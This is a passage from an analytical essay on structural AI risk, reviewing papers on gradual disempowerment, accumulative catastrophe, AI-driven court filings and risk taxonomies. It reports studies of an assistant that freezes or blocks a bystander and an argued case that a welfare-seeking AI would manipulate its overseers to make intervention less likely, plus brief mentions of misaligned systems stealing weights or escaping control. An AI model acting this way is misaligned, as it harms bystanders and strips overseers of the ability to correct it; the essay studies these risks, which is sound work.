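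How much this matters depends on whether power would become concentrated without anyone trying to seize it. Hadshar told Qureshi that she is more worried about worlds in which powerful people deliberately pursue control, and thinks we will probably end up in one. Economic change could still help them succeed by leaving other people with less leverage, which would make structure a risk factor for misuse.

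### A helpful assistant that harms a bystander

Two formal papers examine parts of the dispute in simplified settings. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens to other people when an AI assistant helps only one. On a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, a simulated user and bystander each try to reach a goal, which moves whenever they reach it. The researchers trained the assistant to help the user and gave it no reason to help or harm the bystander.

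They measured each person's influence as the mutual information between the person's actions over three steps and where things stand afterwards. Roughly, this is how much the actions reveal about the result. If somebody is equally likely to choose any of four actions, and each leads to a different outcome, the actions carry two bits of information about the result. If all four lead to the same outcome, they carry none. The bystander's loss is

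D = J(random assistant) − J(trained assistant)

where J is the bystander's total influence over an episode, with later steps counting for less. The assistant disempowers the bystander if D is above zero.

Yang and colleagues proved that this must happen if the assistant chooses actions that help the user and hurt the bystander often enough for the losses to exceed any gains from other actions. Suppose these choices have a total weight of 5, after subtracting what a random assistant would do, and each reduces the bystander's influence by at least 0.4 units. The loss is then at least 2, so a gain of 1.5 from other actions cannot make up for it. The proof doesn't show how often this condition holds, so the researchers also ran simulations on 400 random layouts, 100 for each level of ability.

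| What the assistant can do | Disempowers the bystander when it maximises the user's influence | Disempowers the bystander when it infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. Where it had the ability to freeze the bystander, it often did so when the bystander tried to move near the user. The researchers think an assistant that infers the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, while one that maximises the user's influence already accounts for them.

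Comparing the trained assistant with a random one may exaggerate the harm. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left the box where it was. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by chance, so the trained assistant counts as disempowering the bystander, even though the bystander would have been just as trapped with no assistant.

The experiment shows that an AI system can serve its user and still reduce another person's influence, even when nobody intends harm. But the user remains in control, so the result looks more like a small case of power concentration than disempowerment of everyone. The two training objectives also produced very different results, which shows that the harm depends on how developers design the assistant. Changing that one system can prevent the harm, so in this setting it often fails the one-agent test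 for structural risk.

Structure may matter more when companies decide which assistant to build. Yang and colleagues tested an assistant that gave equal weight to the user's and the bystander's influence. In 106 layouts where the user-focused assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's influence in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user achieved significantly less, so paying customers may prefer an assistant that works only for them.

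If everyone has such an assistant, everyone is also a bystander. Suppose that each of 100 people gains 10 units of influence from their own assistant and loses 0.2 to each of the other 99. Each person ends up with

10 − (99 × 0.2) = −9.8

A person who gave up their assistant would be at −19.8, so everyone keeps theirs and everyone loses. These numbers are invented, and the experiment had only one assistant, so neither shows that such losses occur. The numbers illustrate the kind of loss the paper's argument depends on, a collective loss that loyal AI causes and no individual can prevent. Even in this example, the 100 people could agree on a rule for all assistants if they saw the problem in time.

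### Losing the power to intervene without competition

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes an outcome similar to gradual disempowerment, but with a single AI system and no competition. Humans keep the formal right to override the system but can no longer use it in practice.

Suppose a system would achieve 100 units of its goal without interference, but there is a 10% chance that its overseers will intervene, which would reduce the total by 50 units. Its expected total is 100 − (0.1 × 50) = 95. Lowering the chance of intervention to 2% would raise that to 99. The numbers are invented, but the incentive to make intervention less likely exists for almost any goal that takes time, if the system is certain that intervention can only get in the way.

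A system given the goal of human welfare would not kill everyone, since that would defeat the goal, but it might still manipulate the people who can switch it off. If 10,000 people oversee a system that affects 8 billion, they are about one in 800,000 of the population. If the goal simply adds up everyone's welfare, even a complete loss of welfare for those overseers would reduce the total by only about a millionth. Clark concludes that this loss would not deter the system from any manipulation that served its goal more than trivially.

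The result is narrow because it assumes that manipulation harms only the overseers, that the goal adds up welfare in this simple way, and that the system believes its overseers never correct its mistakes. If the goal treated people's control over their own government as part of everyone's welfare, the loss from manipulation would be much larger. If the system expects useful corrections, it has a reason to keep the overseers independent, and if it is properly uncertain about its goal, it may prefer to defer to them. Clark conjectures that current training normally produces certainty about the goal. It is also unknown whether manipulation would ever be worth the effort and the risk of detection.

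Clark describes the system's goal as correctly specified, but the system manipulates its overseers, and a developer who wants to keep control would not approve of that. The system is therefore misaligned by Kulveit's weaker definition, even though it cares about human welfare. Humans could lose effective control without competition, because a misaligned system could take it by itself. Competition may be another cause, but finding that humans have formal authority and no real influence would not be enough to show that structure was responsible.

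## Harms that accumulate until institutions fail

In stories of gradual disempowerment, institutions keep working but stop serving people. Institutions could also stop working altogether. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh describes how AI might cause this through many harms, such as fraud, faked news and job losses, each far too small to threaten humanity.

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system whose goal conflicts with human survival. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and make society less resilient, until some triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this with climate change, where emissions that matter little individually add up to a large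 effect. The final collapse can be sudden under either hypothesis, so the two differ mainly in what happens beforehand.

### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

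| Harm | The situation in 2040 |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | AI systems continually adapt propaganda to each person, and people who fall for it once become easier to manipulate again |
| Insecurity | Criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids; private laboratories with little expertise develop deadly pathogens; people cannot tell real messages from fakes |
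| Surveillance and lost trust | Democracies and autocracies alike watch their citizens, who begin to censor themselves |
| Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, plans for a basic income have fallen short, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs |
| Rights infringement | AI profiling singles people out for scrutiny, often with no explanation and nobody accountable |

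Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity and essential services. Financial markets, already destabilized by AI, collapse, and people riot. Years of faked media have left them unwilling to trust one another or their governments, which makes it harder to restore order. AI faults that hardly mattered in normal times now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh thinks recovery would be extremely difficult and that irreversible collapse is a real possibility.

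The scenario's trigger does not fit the hypothesis very well. Kasirzadeh writes that "a modest perturbation" could set off the cascade once important systems are fragile enough, but the trigger is a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents. That would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so the scenario reveals little about how much harm an ordinary shock could do to a weakened one.

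She also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which quickly turned from a regional health crisis into a global one. This explains how a collapse could become worldwide, but not why it would be permanent.

### The same shock with strong and weak institutions

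Institutions can weaken for years with little visible effect before the weakness suddenly matters. In this invented example, a shock does 100 units of damage to a country's power supply, hospitals and public offices. Damage causes more damage, because unpaid staff leave and broken equipment overloads whatever still works, so it grows by 10% each month. Meanwhile, institutions repair a fixed amount, R. If the damage is D this month, next month it will be

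1.1D − R

The damage shrinks only if R is more than a tenth of D.

| Repairs each month (R) | Damage after 1 month | Damage after 12 months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | 0 | The country recovers in the eighth month |
| 11 | 99 | 79 | The country recovers in the 26th month |
| 9 | 101 | 121 | The damage has doubled by the 26th month and keeps growing |

When repairs fall from 20 units to 11, recovery from a shock takes three times as long, and when they fall to 9, the same shock leads to collapse.

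Other countries could still prevent the collapse by providing two extra units of repairs a month, if they started within the first seven months. After that, the country would need more. The collapse becomes irreversible only if nobody has enough capacity to spare, so the accumulative hypothesis depends on institutions being weak nearly everywhere at once.

### Is the source the shock or the weakness?

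In the example, the collapse requires both the shock and the weakness. A shock of 70 units would not have destroyed even the weakest of the three countries, and a shock of 250 would have destroyed the strongest.

There is a good argument for blaming the weakness when the shock is common. If a shock of 100 units has a 10% chance of occurring each year, the chance of at least one in 30 years is about 96% (1 − 0.9³⁰). Preventing one shock only gives the weak country a little more time, whereas a country that can repair 20 units a month will survive each shock, provided they don't come close together. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses similar reasoning about wars that result from an AI race. Chin divides each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For these wars, the hazard is the unstable relationship between states,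 and almost any event could be the trigger. Chin admits that the choice of hazard is partly subjective.

The last-step test gives the opposite answer, because the shock, or one of the wars that follow it, always comes after the weakness. The one-agent test again points to the weakness, at least over several decades. Stopping the attackers would have prevented the blackout in Kasirzadeh's story, but another shock would have come eventually, and no single company or government made society fragile.

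Her scenario does poorly on the remaining-risk test, because removing misuse removes the cyberattack, the criminal break-ins, the engineered pathogens and the deliberate propaganda. Job losses, a divided world economy, unstable markets and dependence on unreliable AI would remain, but a milder shock, such as a solar storm or a banking crisis, would then have to cause the collapse.

A solar storm that destroys weak institutions does not count as a separate hazard, because it would not permanently end a resilient civilisation. In that case, the weak institutions are the source of the catastrophe. They are only a risk factor if destroying them takes a shock that could be a catastrophe in its own right, such as a nuclear war.

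It is uncertain whether AI could weaken institutions until they fail without anyone misusing it. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, argue that it could, and call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as universities, the free press and the rule of law. They think AI erodes expertise, cuts short decision-making and isolates people from each other. According to Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, they expect most of this damage to come from AI that is working as intended. If they are right, institutions would still weaken even if misuse and misalignment were eliminated. However, they base their argument on how AI systems work and do not measure how much damage these systems have done. Another legal scholar, Andrew Perlman, published a response within two months, according to Jotwell's review.

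### The same harms as risk factors

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen described many of the same harms in 2022 but called them potential risk factors. A diagram in their paper shows causal links from existing and near-term AI to established existential risks such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and unaligned AI. The links pass through relations among states, companies and citizens, and through the information people receive.

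For example, recommendation systems may polarise voters, and polarised politicians may then fail to pass laws against any of these dangers. Misinformation may lead people to refuse vaccines or masks in a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19. Tension between states matters most in the diagram because it affects five of the six risks. It could encourage the use of nuclear or biological weapons and lead AI developers to neglect safety.

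The two papers overlap most on manipulation, surveillance and lost trust, but they disagree about cyberattacks. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, a cyberattack sets off the collapse. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think cybersecurity matters mainly because it affects relations between states, and don't consider it a primary risk factor. Their diagram also leaves out job losses, which are central to Kasirzadeh's account of economic instability.

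The two papers use opposite labels mostly because their scenarios end differently. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen start from a list of known existential risks and ask how AI could make each one more likely or harder to deal with. Kasirzadeh asks what happens when the harms combine, and she treats the collapse itself as the catastrophe. But her scenario also ends in large wars, which could be on Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's list. If those wars were what made recovery impossible, "risk factor" would describe her scenario fairly well.

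Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not use the label "risk factor" consistently. They say that AI surveillance could help create a stable, repressive regime, and that such a regime would be an existential catastrophe even if no war or pandemic followed. They also mention scholars who regard the breakdown of shared information as an existential risk in its own right. In both cases AI contributes directly to the catastrophe, though deliberate repression counts as misuse rather than structural risk.

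Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, do not choose between calling accumulative risk a source of catastrophe and calling it a risk factor. They treat gradual harm and sudden catastrophe as different ways of examining risk, and note that accumulated effects may contribute to a later catastrophe. Their examples are much smaller in scale. Someone might keep asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and acceptable on its own, but the person gradually finds it harder to consider any other explanation.

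### Resistance

Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario, like that of Kulveit and colleagues, leaves out feedback that would slow the decline. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, people mostly look on as society declines, whereas in the past people have often organised against disruptive technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt training data, and Hollywood writers have used collective bargaining and strikes to demand rules on its use. Jedlička expects resistance to grow, partly because AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier displaced workers.

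He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become powerful enough to redirect its development. A widely believed warning could therefore prevent the outcome it predicts. He also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union, for instance, may handle job losses better than the United States because it has stronger social protection. If he is right, institutions are less likely to weaken everywhere at once, and a country in trouble is more likely to find help.

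Kasirzadeh's account does include some resistance. Citizens oppose surveillance, but their governments respond with more of it. The line on her graph of rising risk also zigzags to allow for temporary recoveries. Jedlička's criticism is therefore strongest as a question about why resistance always fails in Kasirzadeh's account.

Resistance could make collapse either less or more likely. In the invented example, a movement that forced the government to rebuild hospitals would increase repairs, but a violent one would add to the damage. Jedlička foresees conflict between people who depend on the AI industry for their living and people it has displaced, and thinks it could become violent. A scenario that omits such conflict is less realistic, and may be too optimistic in some respects and too pessimistic in others.

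Kasirzadeh and Kulveit could answer that AI weakens people's capacity to resist. Jedlička reads Kulveit and colleagues as assuming that security forces with AI could hold off a revolution. There is some evidence that this has begun to happen. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite Carnegie Endowment research that found AI surveillance spreading faster, and to a wider range of countries, than experts had commonly understood. Kasirzadeh cites the use of spyware against opposition politicians in Greece and civil society groups in Poland, and research on surveillance and self-censorship in Uganda and Zimbabwe. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that AI could obstruct legal reform if it enforced every law perfectly.

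This evidence makes it plausible that some people would be afraid to protest, but it does not show that a government could contain a movement as large as mass unemployment might produce. Jedlička concedes that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI and that nothing guarantees societies will correct themselves in time. He also notes that revolutions often surprise even their participants, so the small size of today's protests is weak evidence about the size of later ones.

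### Courts under strain

Courts are a useful place to look for early signs of institutional erosion because researchers can count cases and documents. AI makes a legal complaint much less work to write, but judges still have to read what people file.

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share in which people represented themselves had long been about 11%, but rose to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar rise, from 11.33% to 16.94%, using about 2.8 million filings. The Decoder reports that self-represented plaintiffs accounted for 59% of the growth in federal civil lawsuits. It also reports that more than 90% of US civil cases go through state or local courts, where the effect may be larger.

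The timing alone does not prove that AI caused the increase. But MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* notes that the increase is clearest in simple cases that rely heavily on standard documents, such as consumer credit disputes, and that a growing share of complaints read like AI text. In state courts, Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) describes research that found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. The researchers calibrated their method on filings with invented citations, which almost certainly came from AI. They also showed that such estimates can be very unreliable, since one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings.

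Federal judges have called the surge in AI-assisted litigation by people without lawyers an "existential threat" to the judiciary, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*. Wilkins (2026), in *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*, reports that three Florida appeal judges criticised a family lawyer for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments". Shah and Levy find that self-represented cases have become "heavier", with more motions for judges to handle, according to 404 Media. In *Pro Se Automation*, they point out that the federal courts cannot refuse cases wholesale and cannot expect many new judges soon.

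So far, the courts look strained but far from collapse. AI Directory's summary of the federal research reports no increase in dismissals and no evidence that cases took longer. Some of the additional plaintiffs may have good claims that they could not previously afford to bring, so part of the extra work may come from courts serving more people. Even if the worst warnings proved correct, the failure of one country's courts would not permanently end humanity's ability to shape its future. The collapse Kasirzadeh describes would also require failures in other institutions and countries, each making the others worse.

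Courts have begun to defend themselves against AI filings, the kind of corrective response that Jedlička finds missing from the scenarios. In November 2026, a Florida appeals court barred a disbarred lawyer from filing documents on his own behalf in his case after he had "flooded" a trial court with AI filings (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). A month earlier, a British Columbia appeal judge had warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*). Such limits do harm if they also keep out people who have real grievances but cannot afford a lawyer.

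AI's effect on public trust is harder to separate from other causes. According to Jotwell, polls show trust in institutions falling year after year, but many things besides AI could explain this. Li and colleagues describe the same difficulty with individuals. If someone becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have contributed, or the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated, or both. They add that AI companions can help, and cite studies in which people briefly felt less lonely after using one.

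Under the accumulative hypothesis, institutions may appear to cope until shortly before they fail, so normal performance does not rule the hypothesis out. This makes it hard to test, and Kasirzadeh calls for monitoring that could detect accumulating damage before it reaches a critical threshold. In the invented example, the clearest warning is that recovery time rises from eight months to 26 while the country can still recover. For courts, researchers could measure how long it takes to clear the backlog after each surge in cases, and whether that time is growing.

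## How published risk classifications place structural risk

Kasirzadeh treats accumulating harms as a possible source of catastrophe, while Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call many of the same harms risk factors. Broader classifications of AI risk disagree in a similar way, partly because researchers sort risks for different purposes, such as finding places to intervene, identifying who is accountable, or grouping problems that have similar technical solutions. A risk they list as a "source" may therefore still need a separate hazard before it can cause a catastrophe.

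### Structure as a source or a separate class

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists four "risk sources": malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AI systems. It describes the cause of AI races as "environmental/structural", malicious use as intentional, organisational failures as accidental, and the danger from a rogue AI as internal to the system.

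The paper describes a race that pushes companies and countries either to deploy unsafe AI or to hand over control to AI. As with competition over safety decisions, the race is a risk factor if it leads to the release of an unsafe system. It could be a source if everyone instead hands over control to AI that works as intended. In one of the paper's examples, armies might automate weapons and cyberattacks until an accident grew into a war before anyone could intervene. War is a separate hazard, so the race is a risk factor in this case. Companies might also automate work until society depended on AI, and the race could be a source of that harm because it doesn't require a faulty system. In the long run, natural selection might favour selfish AI systems that displace humans, but those systems would be misaligned.

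Hendrycks and colleagues chose the four sources because they "warrant intervention". They recommend safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI to counter races. The sources can overlap and still be useful for choosing interventions. If a race led a company to ignore its safety staff and release a system that escaped, the disaster would involve races, organisational risks and rogue AI.

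Critch and Russell (2023) base their classification in *TASRA* on accountability. They ask a series of questions about any AI technology that harms society on a large scale, and the first "no" determines the harm's category.

| Question | Type of risk if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did the creators expect it to have a major effect on society? | "Bigger than expected" |
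| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | "Worse than expected" |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Wilful indifference |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Criminal weaponisation |

If every answer is yes, the risk is state weaponisation. The method resembles fault-tree analysis, in which engineers divide possible failures into branches that together cover every case. Critch and Russell describe diffusion of responsibility as a hedge, because the other types all require creators with identifiable intentions.

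Their real example of diffused responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and cut the value of the US stock market by more than $1 trillion within minutes. People later reversed the damage. In a fictional example, employers use a free program to predict which job applicants are likely to be arrested. People who resemble past offenders can't find work, and more of them steal to get by. The police use the program too, so they arrest more unemployed people, and the program then rates people like them as even more likely to be arrested. This cycle makes the predictions come true, and no single employer or police force causes it.

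The questions work less well for races between AI developers. If a company knowingly releases a dangerous system because its competitors are about to do the same, it is clearly accountable for that system. Critch and Russell's method would classify a resulting disaster as wilful indifference and omit the race.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It defines systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. The two it covers are effects on the labour market and threats to human autonomy. It reports no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. On autonomy, early evidence suggests that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and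 make people trust its answers too readily.

The systemic risks that Bengio and colleagues list are much smaller harms than a permanent loss of human control. The group discusses AI systems escaping control under the heading of malfunctions, and says competitive pressure makes risk harder to manage because it can lead developers to prioritize speed. It included Kasirzadeh, Davidson, Hadshar and two people who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so ignorance of the bolder arguments is unlikely to explain why the list is modest. The report's focus on evidence is a more likely explanation.

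The word "systemic" can also mislead because, as Bengio and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might pose a systemic risk under the Act, but their report would discuss that risk under malicious use.

### Competition as a cause and an amplifier

Clarke's *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* classifies some structural risks as sources of catastrophe and others as risk factors. One source is "value erosion", in which AI strengthens the influence of competition until humanity is essentially powerless, even though people never explicitly lose control to AI systems. Conflict and damage to public reasoning are risk factors because they make it harder for people to cooperate against other dangers. Public reasoning could suffer even without deliberate misuse, for example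 if personalised media split people into groups that no longer trust the same information.

A commenter suggested moving value erosion to a new category, "long-term AI misuse", and Clarke agreed with most of the commenter's suggestions. But if misuse means deliberately causing harm, value erosion fits better in its original category, because competition could erode human values without anyone intending it.

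*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates the effects of structure from the pressures that contribute to them. Its three main classes are misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. The systemic risks include mass unemployment, concentrated power, and people losing abilities because they depend on AI, none of which requires an individual AI system to behave badly. The paper lists competitive races, corporate indifference and failures to coordinate separately, as "risk amplifiers" that make all three classes more likely and more severe.

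These risks can be pictured as a sequence in which misalignment arises when developers train a system, misuse becomes possible when they release it, and systemic risks grow as it spreads through the economy. Competition adds to the danger at every stage because it leads companies to shorten their tests, release products before they can block harmful uses, and drop human oversight that slows them down.

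Describing competition as an amplifier is less accurate for the last stage. If companies replace human judgement only because their competitors do, there might be no risk to amplify without competition. In that case, competition amplifies misuse and misalignment and also causes the systemic risk.

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) includes both structural causes and feedback loops in a framework based on complex systems research. Factors in a feedback loop are hard to label as causes or effects because the label depends on where the analyst starts. For example, competition might lead companies to automate, and automation might then make competition faster and harsher.

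*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists competitive deployment as a separate pathway to catastrophe, alongside misalignment, harmful human use and organisational failure. It describes the pathways as "distinct but interacting" and notes that competitive pressure may weaken safeguards. It warns against merging them into one equation and doesn't estimate how much of the danger comes from competition alone. A company that releases a misaligned system to keep up with a competitor would fall under two pathways, so listing competition separately doesn't show that it is a source of catastrophe rather than a risk factor.

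### Why Google DeepMind left structural risk out

In Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah and colleagues divide AI risks into four areas by main cause. Misuse comes from an adversarial user, misalignment from an adversarial AI system, mistakes from the complexity of the world, and structural risks from incentives, culture and similar conditions. They chose these areas to group routes to harm that call for similar remedies.

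The paper states that "this is not a categorization", because the areas overlap and do not cover everything. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own model weights, which would involve both misalignment and misuse. The paper suggests that developers should usually combine the remedies for both in such cases.

The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they think ordinary safety engineering can make severe harm from them very unlikely. They leave out structural risks because they see these as "a much bigger category" in which each problem often needs its own solution, and because AI developers are poorly placed to provide the solutions. These often require new norms or institutions, and people may first need a political debate about what would count as a solution.

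Shah and colleagues excluded structural risks, but not because they thought them small. One of the group, Allan Dafoe, helped introduce the structural perspective in 2019. They also expect their technical work to help with structural risks indirectly. If developers learn to train models toward almost any standard of behaviour, governments can set standards that would be too vague to write into ordinary software.

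This is a reasonable limit for a technical plan, but it means that if competition leads a company to release a misaligned system, the plan offers ways to align or contain the system and leaves the competition for others to address. Shah and colleagues do hope that their paper will help developers agree on common standards and avoid "a potential race to the bottom".

The classifications agree more than their labels suggest once races between developers are separated from the slow loss of human influence.

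| Classification | Races between AI developers | Slow loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | One of four sources | Included under races |
| Critch and Russell | No type of their own | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Bengio and colleagues | A difficulty in managing risk | Partly covered by threats to autonomy |
| Grey and Segerie | Amplifier | Systemic risk |
| *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* | A separate pathway | Can be existential without a sudden catastrophe |
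| Shah and colleagues | A possible cause of lower safety standards | Structural risk |

Most of these researchers either treat races as making other dangers worse or describe them in a way that fits a risk factor. They more often treat slow loss of influence as a danger in its own right.

### Giving competition its own probability

When a risk has its own category, experts can give it its own probability, which is easy to misread. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 AI risks in three rounds in late 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and could revise their own. Each expert rated the severity of only the risks they knew about.

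On average, the experts gave "competitive dynamics" a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no additional measures. A catastrophe meant at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is a much lower bar than extinction or a permanent loss of control. Forecasting tournaments that set the bar at 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

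The study defines competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of developers or states releasing unsafe, error-prone systems. This describes a risk factor, although the experts gave it its own 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe. They gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance. The two figures add up to 38.1%, but that would be the chance of at least one such catastrophe only if the two never overlapped. If every catastrophe due to competition also involved dangerous capabilities, the combined chance would still be 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for combined probabilities, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

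With "pragmatic" measures against AI risks, the estimate for competition fell by more than half, to about 7%, while the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by less than half, to 12%. This may mean the experts thought competition was easier to address, but the study did not specify the measures, so different experts may have imagined different policies.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides the probability another way, by whether an existential outcome involves a civilisation-scale catastrophe:

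P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome given catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without catastrophe)

Here "catastrophe" means a disaster from which humanity might still recover. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of causing one, and that one in five of these leads to an existential outcome. That adds 2 percentage points to existential risk. If there is also a 1% chance that people permanently lose control without any such disaster, the total is 3%. Leaving out the 1% would mean assuming that gradual disempowerment can't happen on its own.

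The last term still does not measure structural risk. A gradual takeover by misaligned systems would belong in it, and a war that competition helped cause would belong in the first term. Measuring the risk that structure adds by itself would require applying the remaining-risk test to both terms.

### Responsibility for structural risks

The label also affects who is expected to act. Saeri and colleagues found that experts considered the developers of general-purpose AI highly or primarily responsible for nearly all 24 risks. The experts gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similar ratings for most of the risks. They rated members of the public among the most vulnerable but much less responsible, and one expert wrote that the public lacks "both the agency and systemic leverage" to reduce the risks.

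These ratings are in tension with a developer's decision to leave structural risks to new institutions. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because each rating combined judgments about who should act, who can act and whose conduct contributes to the harm. For example, a company can contribute to a race and have a duty to help end it without being able to end it alone.

Saeri and colleagues worry about an "accountability sink", in which many people share responsibility and nobody acts on it. A developer under competitive pressure may also press the government for weaker rules, so developers and governments, the two groups that experts consider most responsible, could fail together. Classifying races as "governance problems" can help prevent this only if some government has both the power and the intention to deal with those races.

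### Would solving alignment and preventing misuse be enough?

Most of the danger from competitive dynamics, as the study defines them, would disappear if AI systems were reliably safe and nobody misused them, because developers would have no unsafe systems to release. Part of the danger would remain under the broader definition of a race that Hendrycks and colleagues use, because companies and armies could still hand control to systems that work as intended.

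Grey and Segerie's systemic risks would also remain if every system were aligned, because they do not depend on any system behaving badly. Shah and colleagues' definition of structural risk excludes harm that aligning one system would have prevented, but aligning every system might still prevent some of the remaining harm, as Christiano argued about the production web.

The expert survey gives some support to the view that technical work would not be enough. Even with pragmatic measures, the experts gave concentrated power an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and the same for inequality and unemployment. Saeri and colleagues say these risks persist in large part because of economies of scale and links between commercial and political power, which safeguards built into a model can't remove. But $100 billion in losses from unemployment would count as a catastrophe under the survey's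 definition, so these figures show very little about the risk of a permanent catastrophe.

### Are risk factors neglected?

Krueger suspects that too few people recognise how much AI risk is structural. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) makes the related complaint that warnings have focused "almost exclusively" on systems becoming too powerful, autonomous or misaligned to control. "Normalisation of deviance" means that people gradually accept departures from a standard because earlier departures did no harm. Drawing on three past technological disasters, the paper argues that AI companies could drift toward failure in this way without negligence or malice. They might drift even while completing every safety check, because the drift would also affect how they carried out the checks.

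"Almost exclusively" is too strong for published classifications. Races and organisational risks made up half of Hendrycks and colleagues' 2023 list, and competition tied for the highest average severity in the expert survey. Every expert in the survey also chose the three risks that concerned them most, and competition was not among the five most popular choices, which hints at neglect. However, only experts who knew about competition had rated its severity, and they may have been more worried about it than the others.

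A separate category doesn't guarantee attention either. Shah and colleagues gave structural risk its own area and then set it aside. By contrast, investigators of the Uber crash classed weak state oversight as only a contributing factor but addressed most of their recommendations to authorities.

In systems safety, a hazard is a condition that can lead to an accident but has not yet done so. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this idea to the organisations that develop AI. It lists organisational practices as hazards and gives examples of disasters in which research found that such practices were contributing factors or preconditions. Engineers who think this way try to design the hazard out of the system instead of waiting to see what triggers it. The paper argues that AI research pays too little attention to this approach, and its evidence supports that narrower claim.

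How much a risk is neglected seems to depend more on whether somebody has the authority and a reason to deal with it than on whether it is called a source of catastrophe or a risk factor.

### When "structural" covers too much

A category can also become so broad that it explains very little. Krueger's *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* points out that races and corner-cutting appear even in the AI risk stories of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher best known for warning about misaligned superintelligence. This is a fair point about why people build dangerous systems, but if every story with a race in it counts as structural, the category includes a large part of misalignment risk. We could then accept that most AI risk is structural without learning whether solving alignment would remove the danger.

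Shah and colleagues also give very mixed examples of structural risk, including AI companions that distract people from real relationships, long-lasting dictatorships, attacks that states can plausibly deny, and the possible mistreatment of conscious AI. A dictator who uses AI surveillance to stay in power intends to do so, which conflicts with their description of structural risks as harms that nobody intends. Their four areas are meant to group risks with similar remedies, but they say that structural risks often need a separate remedy each. By that standard, structural risk looks more like a category for whatever didn't fit the other three areas.

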